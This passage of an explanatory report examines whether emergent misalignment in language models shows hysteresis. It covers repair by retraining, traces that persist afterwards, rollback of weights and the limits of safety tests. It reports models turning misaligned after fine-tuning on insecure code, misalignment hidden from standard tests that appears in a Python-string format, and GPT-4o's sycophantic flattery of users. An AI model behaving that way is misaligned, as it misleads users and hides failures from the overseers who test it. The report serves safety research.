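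At a temperature of 0.767, for example, the loop has a stable cycle of two steps in which the most probable tokens are "is" and "it". This cycle disappears at a fold point at α = 0.0628. Just beyond the fold, the loop lingers near the vanished cycle, as the textbook oscillation does below its own fold point. This slow passage takes 14 rounds of the old cycle when α is 0.0001 beyond the fold, and 144 rounds at 0.000003 beyond. Jones used the model's derivatives to forecast passage times at four other fold points. In 42 of 48 cases, the forecast was within one round of the actual time, and the other six passages were 3 to 5 percent shorter than forecast.

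#### Two stable cycles at the same settings

Jones proved that two cycles are both stable at α = 0.06468 and a temperature of 0.711. The first repeats "is it" in two steps, and the second repeats a blank line, "The" and "existence" in three. The proof uses interval arithmetic, in which a computer replaces every number with a range certain to contain the exact value, so rounding errors cannot affect the conclusion. It shows that after eight rounds a tiny deviation from the two-step cycle shrinks to less than a ten-millionth of its size, and one from the three-step cycle shrinks to about a thousandth. The proof guarantees only extremely small basins of attraction, but simulations reach both cycles from starting points much farther away.

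To find out how common such coexistence is, Jones divided a region of steering strengths and temperatures into 49,152 cells and simulated the grid eight times. In four of the runs, every cell started from the same state, which differed from run to run. In the other four, each cell started from its neighbour's final state, as when an experimenter sweeps a parameter. Two families of cycles appeared, and both occurred in 9,675 cells, about 20 percent of the grid.

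These runs also show that a jump can occur without a loss of stability. When every run starts from the same state, the loop sometimes switches from one family to the other between neighbouring cells. Jones examined eight of these switches. At two, one family ended. At two others, both families remained stable on both sides, and the fixed starting state had only passed from one basin of attraction into the other. The remaining four were unclear. Most tests of language models also start from the same state each time, so a jump in their results need not mean that the earlier behaviour has become unstable.

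One family of cycles also has the S-shaped branch typical of hysteresis. At a temperature of 0.7015, a six-step cycle is stable up to α = 0.072992, where it meets an unstable cycle. The branch of unstable cycles runs back to α = 0.072793, where it meets a second stable six-step cycle. Both six-step cycles are stable for α between 0.072907 and 0.072992. The system should therefore follow different paths as α slowly rises and falls, although Jones traced the branch by calculation and did not report a closed hysteresis loop. Both stable states are oscillations, as in the earlier equation with two sizes of oscillation, so this is not a jump from rest.

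The loop also has soft transitions. Like the Hopf bifurcation, period doubling can be supercritical or subcritical, and a cubic coefficient determines which. Jones calculated this coefficient at two period doublings and found that both were supercritical, meaning that the difference between successive rounds grows from zero. Close to the transition, the measured difference was within 0.5 percent of the prediction. Jones did not classify the longer series of doublings that leads to chaos. The same model can therefore have both soft and hard transitions, depending on the steering strength and temperature.

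#### How far the result reaches

Ordinary text generation differs from the averaged loop because the program picks a single token at each step and the text grows. Random picks also disturb the loop. Near one fold point, the loop lingered for a mean of 120 steps when Jones fed back the exact average, but for only 7.8 when Jones averaged eight randomly picked tokens. With single tokens, it rarely lingered. A stable cycle in the averaged loop might therefore not last in ordinary generation.

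Recording only the text can also make a chaotic loop look periodic. Along one line of settings, Jones found 182 chaotic cases. In 65 of them, the most probable token followed an exactly repeating pattern for 2,000 steps, even though the probabilities behind the tokens never settled into a cycle.

Jones scanned models with up to 72 billion weights and found chaos and repeating cycles in all three model families, but studied the fold points in detail only in the smallest model. Jones did not test any safety property, and notes that this kind of instability is neither misalignment nor evidence of it.

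### A verdict for each case

Only the penalised network and the averaged feedback loop clearly resemble a hard onset, and in both the jump comes from a fold point, with no Hopf point involved. No experiment described here has tested whether emergent misalignment has two stable states that coexist at the same share of harmful data.

| Case | Jump in the settled state | Two coexisting states | Different paths up and down | Verdict |
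|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment as the share of harmful data changes | Not established; the rate rises with the share | Not tested | Not tested | Type unknown |
| Emergent misalignment during training | Not tested; the change is over time | Not tested | Not tested | Type unknown, and Rao and colleagues dispute the signatures of an abrupt change |
| Steering with a fresh prompt (Frising and Balcells) | Steps in a forced choice | Not tested | Impossible, since nothing carries over | Steps without hysteresis |
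| Theory of grokking (Rubin and colleagues) | Yes for neurons; more gradual for the network | Yes, among neurons | Outside the theory | First-order in theory |
| Grokking in clock addition (Bi and colleagues) | Sharp transition likely | None found | Not tested | Type unresolved |
| Small network with a weight penalty (Ersoy and Wiesner) | Yes, at a fold point | Yes, until noise ends one | Yes | Resembles hard onset |
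| Averaged feedback loop (Jones) | Yes, at fold points | Proved | Expected from the S-shaped branch | Resembles hard onset at fold points and soft onset at two period doublings |

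## Does an AI's behaviour return when the cause of the shift is removed?

An AI's original behaviour often returns when the cause of the shift is removed. OpenAI made a misaligned language model behave normally again by training it on 120 correct examples. But retrained models can keep traces of the earlier training, and nobody has measured how far the share of harmful data must fall before the misbehaviour stops. That measurement would help distinguish a soft onset from a hard one.

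### What a strict test needs

The slow sweeps of the heated tube have a counterpart in fine-tuning. With the share of harmful examples as the control parameter, a strict test for hysteresis has four requirements:

1. The share rises and falls through the same values while training continues on the same copy.
2. Training at each value lasts until the behaviour stops changing.
3. The models under comparison have had the same total amount of training.
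4. A copy that arrived from above and a copy that arrived from below still differ after long further training at the same value.

The fourth requirement guards against mistaking slow settling for a second stable state. Suppose a score has only one settled value at each parameter value, and 200 training steps close 63 percent of the gap to it. One copy trains for 400 steps at the final parameter value. Another trains for 200 steps at a different parameter value, then 200 at the final one. The two copies then differ by 23 percent of the distance between the two settled values. After 800 more steps at the final parameter value, the difference is 0.4 percent. If two stable states coexisted and the copies were in different ones, the difference would remain.

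Waiting too long can also spoil the test, because chance fluctuations can trigger the jumps early, as in the heated tube. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) notes the same effect in a model of how people take up AI. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026) simulates an AI system in which one task can create further tasks. The simulation held each load for 1,500 time units and produced a clear hysteresis loop. In a single unit of that system, however, a fluctuation ended the working state inside the bistable range after about 10,000 time units, so much longer waits could have erased the loop.

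### A path test in preference training

The nearest thing to such a test in a language model concerns direct preference optimization, or DPO. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It starts at zero, and training reduces the loss

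ln(1 + e^(−βh)).

The implied probability of choosing the preferred answer is 1/(1 + e^(−βh)). It reaches 90 percent at h = 220 when β = 0.01, but at h = 110 when β = 0.02, so a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point.

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) compared Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, after 200 steps at β = 0.01 and after 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Pollanen scored the models on three logic questions by comparing the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, so a positive score means that the model favours the correct ones. Over five random seeds, the average score was +0.29 for the models kept at 0.01 throughout and −0.12 for those that started at 0.02.

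A paired t-test, which compares the two paths seed by seed, gives p = 0.032. The Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks and signs of the differences, gives p = 0.0625, the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs, because all five differences have the same sign. The score for following a required format also fell, from −0.76 to −1.02 (p = 0.021). Resistance to false claims fell from −0.75 to −1.71, but the seeds varied too much to rule out chance (p = 0.109).

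This is reasonable evidence of path dependence, because the outcomes differed at the same final β. Pollanen calls it hysteresis, but the detour also involved twice as much training. If the logic score simply fell by 0.2 for every 100 steps at any β, the detour would end 0.4 lower, almost exactly the observed gap. A third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the effect of the detour from the effect of the extra training. Pollanen also did not show that the score had settled after 200 steps, and did not approach β = 0.01 from a lower value.

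Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure" and concludes that too much of it does lasting damage. This interpretation is doubtful, because in the usual derivation of DPO a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. The effect is less clear in a short run, where β also multiplies the first updates. The comparison of the two paths doesn't depend on which interpretation is right.

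The study also includes a sweep through 13 values of β, but each run started from a fresh copy of the model, so the sweep could not show hysteresis. In the main run, the logic score was positive only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, never exceeded 0.16, and was negative at 0.009. Five runs at 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so noise may explain some of these changes of sign. The score is also a crude measure of reasoning because it averages only three questions. At 0.010, the three results were +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, which gave an average of +0.04.

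### Repair with a few examples

A model can recover from emergent misalignment very quickly. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. OpenAI then trained it on secure code, and after 30 steps of four examples each, the rate of misaligned answers was 0 percent.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full paper on the same work, reports that 35 steps of retraining on secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, which came from one ambiguous answer. Retraining on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model OpenAI retrained on health advice also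 wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on an unrelated subject may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour but leave more of the original habit.

OpenAI caused the misalignment with a dataset of 6,000 examples of insecure code, but fewer might have been enough, so we can't conclude that repair is fifty times easier than damage.

Fast repair does not show that the onset was soft. The repair data contained no deliberately harmful examples, which corresponds to switching the heater off, and a tube with hard onset also falls silent then. Soft and hard onset differ at intermediate shares of harmful data. In *Persona Features*, fresh copies of GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75 percent of the code examples were insecure, or when 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong. OpenAI did not test whether a misaligned model stays misaligned when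 retrained on a mixture too mild to misalign a fresh copy, which would indicate a second stable state.

Other researchers have also found that misaligned models can be repaired quickly. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* reports that models returned to their original levels of alignment after fine-tuning on optimistic opinions about the future of AI. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, misaligned three models with two to eight billion weights and found that a few training steps on correct advice removed most of the misalignment.

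Rao and colleagues alternated risky and safe financial advice. At first, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Under those conditions, 40 safe examples sharply reduced misaligned answers, and the model stayed aligned when the risky advice returned. This looks like path dependence, because the same risky data had misaligned the model the first time. But when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, a repaired model could become misaligned again. They also state in their abstract that rapid repair largely disappeared with this control, although their detailed results mainly show the renewed misalignment.

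In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), one kind of narrow retraining reduced the misalignment from two harmful datasets but had no effect on misalignment from bad medical advice. The first two datasets had weakened the skill that the retraining taught, while the medical advice had improved it. The paper suggests that such retraining works by restoring abilities that harmful training has damaged. Training the models to recognise their own text, an ability that all three datasets had damaged, did reduce the misalignment.

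Repeated repair may also become less effective. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that more unsafe behaviour tended to remain after each of five rounds of harm and repair. OpenAI likewise limits its conclusion about light retraining to this type of misalignment.

Steering can reduce misalignment without retraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment by adjusting single internal features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar effect from reactivating features that harmful training had weakened. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the misbehaviour should return when the steering stops.

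### What remains after the score returns

A model can return to its original score without returning to its original state. Huang and colleagues tested this in three stages. They trained a model on one kind of answer, such as safe ones, and then on the opposite kind until its score was back to within 0.5 percentage points of the starting value for safety, or 3 for misalignment. Finally, they repeated the first kind of training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the model learned in the third.

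The score can hide such a difference. Suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt, two safe (A and B) and two unsafe (C and D).

| | A | B | C | D | Safe in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| After training on A and reversal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A test that counts safe answers gives 50 percent for both models. Now train each of them on answer A again. Let S be the total probability of a safe answer, aᵢ the share of answer i among the safe answers, and bᵢ its share among the unsafe ones. In the simplest version of the theory by Huang and colleagues, each step changes S by an amount proportional to

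S(1 − S)[(a_A − b_A) − SΣaᵢ² + (1 − S)Σbᵢ²].

The first difference in the bracket is the "driving force" of the training data. It is 0.2 for the original model and 0.8 for the retrained one, because A makes up a larger share of the retrained model's safe answers. The other two terms form the "rebound force" and cancel here. The retrained model therefore improves four times as fast at first, although both models had the same score.

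The rebound force may also explain why some safety training is fragile. Σaᵢ² is 1 if every safe answer is the same sentence, but 0.1 if ten safe sentences are equally common, and the pull away from the safe state is then weaker. Huang and colleagues trained models on refusals that ranged from one fixed sentence to ten writing styles. Among models that started equally safe, those trained on more uniform refusals lost their safety faster under later training.

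To look for traces directly, they measured how probable the first-stage answers were after the score returned to its starting value. Here are the average probabilities per token, converted from log-probabilities, for one of three runs with Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights.

| Steps in the first stage | Safe answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 25.3% | 9.8% |
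| 128 | 31.6% | 12.5% |
| 256 | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| 512 | 34.5% | 14.6% |
| 1,024 | 35.3% | 11.9% |

The probabilities never fell back to the original model's values. However, that comparison can't isolate the effect of the first stage, because the original model had gone through neither stage. The second stage alone could have changed the probabilities, for example by making the model more familiar with the topics. Training a model on only the second stage would show how much. The probabilities of safe answers also rose steadily as the first stage lengthened from 128 to 1,024 steps, which is better evidence that it had a lasting effect. The trend for misaligned answers was noisy.

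This result bears on the elasticity account that Ji and colleagues proposed in 2025. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to move back towards the patterns it learned in pretraining, the long initial training on general text, much as a stretched spring returns to its original length. Huang and colleagues also saw a rapid return, and its speed hardly depended on how long the first stage had lasted. But a pull towards pretraining does not explain why models with more first-stage training kept larger traces. The two accounts are compatible if a model moves most of the way back but keeps a small lasting change.

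The pull may not be universal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) continued to train models on multiple-choice questions and Python code and found no sign of elasticity, since the models' misalignment rates stayed about the same. That training was unrelated to alignment, whereas Huang and colleagues mostly trained in the opposite direction, and this difference in data may explain the different results.

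By the strict standard, these traces show path dependence. But the second stage ended as soon as the score matched, so the models had probably not settled, and further training might have erased the traces. Faster relearning does not show whether the onset was soft or hard, because in both textbook equations an oscillation reaches full size sooner when it starts from a larger leftover motion.

Traces can also affect behaviour in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, its rate of misaligned answers to standard questions was close to zero. The rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41 percent, when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code. These misaligned answers were still rare and came from two of the eight questions,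 but the original GPT-4o gave none in that format.

A model's old behaviour can also return without its weights returning to their old values. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers built a steering effect permanently into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The steered behaviour could fade, but the relevant part of the weight change was almost at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit. Fine-tuning had restored the old behaviour through a different change to the weights.

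Preventing misalignment during training can work much better than trying to remove it afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking one internal direction during two rounds of harmful training kept misalignment at 0.024 percent, versus 25.3 percent without the block. Blocking the direction in an already misaligned model removed only about a third of the misalignment. The trained model may have had other ways of producing the behaviour, or the later block may have been weaker, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

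Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found in *Representational Inertia* that fine-tuned models retain much of what produced their earlier behaviour, which can help with repair but also makes safety training easier to undo.

### Restoring saved weights

A developer can return an AI model directly to an earlier state by restoring its saved weights. A heated tube can't be reset this way, so an experimenter who lowers the heater power still has to wait for the air to settle by itself. In the textbook equation with hard onset, restoring the weights is like setting the amplitude r to zero without changing μ.

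Once back at rest, the system stays there below the Hopf point but starts to oscillate again above it. Similarly, a developer who restores an AI's weights and then repeats the same training should expect the same shift in behaviour, unless chance played a large part in it the first time.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions as a quick partial remedy. On 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI reported that its pre-release tests had looked good and that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that none of the tests measured sycophancy. The rollback gives no evidence about whether the onset was soft or hard, because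 OpenAI replaced the weights instead of reversing the training that had changed them.

Developers may not have to go back to the start of training to recover an aligned model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models became misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code. At step 8 they could already do the task and were still aligned. In some other cases, the model stayed aligned only if training stopped after 75 to 87 percent of the progress on the task.

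Restoring the weights does not undo what the model did in the meantime. A user may have followed its advice, and an agent may have sent a message or changed a file. If the developer published the weights, other people may keep their copies. Zhang and colleagues point out that people fine-tune open models and pass them on, so altered versions can keep circulating after the developer withdraws the original.

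Data that a model produced can also remain after the model is withdrawn. Sharma and Trivedi cite work by Cloud and colleagues in which one model passed behavioural traits to another through apparently unrelated data, but only when both had started from the same weights. An earlier version restored in the withdrawn model's place normally shares that starting point, so training it on the withdrawn model's output could bring back some of the unwanted behaviour.

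Saved conversations and notes could also make a shift in behaviour persist. If an agent keeps them after a rollback, the restored model reads the withdrawn version's output as part of its prompt. Earlier output then affects later output, as in Jones's feedback loop, so hysteresis is possible even with the original weights. A complete reset would have to clear these records too.

People's habits may not return either. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* presents a model in which greater use of AI goes with lower average skill. In this model, a temporary change that makes AI more attractive can move a population into a state of high use and low skill that persists after the original conditions return. This is a theoretical result about users, but restoring an AI's weights would also leave this effect in place.

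### Consequences for safety tests

If the onset is soft, the settled rate of failures grows from zero, so small failures should appear before large ones. A developer who notices them can reduce the share of harmful data and expect the failures to decline. But the tests have to be large enough to catch the first ones. Rao and colleagues used 400 answers for each measurement. If the true failure rate were 0.41 percent and failures were independent, a test of that size would show none about 19 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one would require about 730 answers.

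Internal measurements may give an earlier warning than behavioural tests. In *Persona Features*, a feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was harmful, while the behavioural tests still found no misaligned answers. Like critical slowing down, this can indicate that a change is under way, but it does not show whether the behaviour will grow gradually or jump.

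If the onset is hard, a test that finds no misalignment may show only that the model is currently in the aligned state. A second, misaligned state could be stable at the same share of harmful data, and tests that always begin with an aligned model might never reach it. Similarly, small disturbances do not set off the large oscillation in Keldysh's flutter model.

Finding such a state requires a large disturbance. A developer could misalign an isolated copy of the model, train it further on the data planned for the real one, and compare it with a copy that had the same amount of training but was never misaligned. A lasting difference would reveal a second state. The developer could then lower the share of harmful data in steps to find where the misbehaviour ends. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because a model with billions of weights can be disturbed in many other ways.

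Harder prompts cannot replace these tests, because a prompt does not change the weights, but they are still necessary. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions even after fine-tuning on a mixture with 90 percent insecure code. When it was told to answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0 percent, and it was 22.3 percent with only 20 percent insecure code. The standard test therefore missed most of the misbehaviour across a wide range of mixtures.

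Some evidence is grounds for optimism, since light retraining has worked in several model families and developers can restore saved weights exactly. No experiment has found a misaligned state that persists when the model is trained on data that leaves a fresh model aligned. There are also reasons for worry, because hardly anyone has looked for such a state, retrained models relearn misbehaviour faster, and standard tests can miss any remaining misalignment.

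The optimistic view has better support for emergent misalignment after a short fine-tuning run, because researchers have repeatedly reversed the misalignment. It has much less support for agents with long-lasting memory, or for models whose unwanted behaviour developed over long and varied training, where repair may work differently. Tests with a misaligned copy are also fairly cheap after a short fine-tuning run but very expensive for a whole training programme. A developer who plans to rely on retraining in an emergency can at least rehearse it on a misaligned copy before release and keep the earlier weights in case retraining fails.
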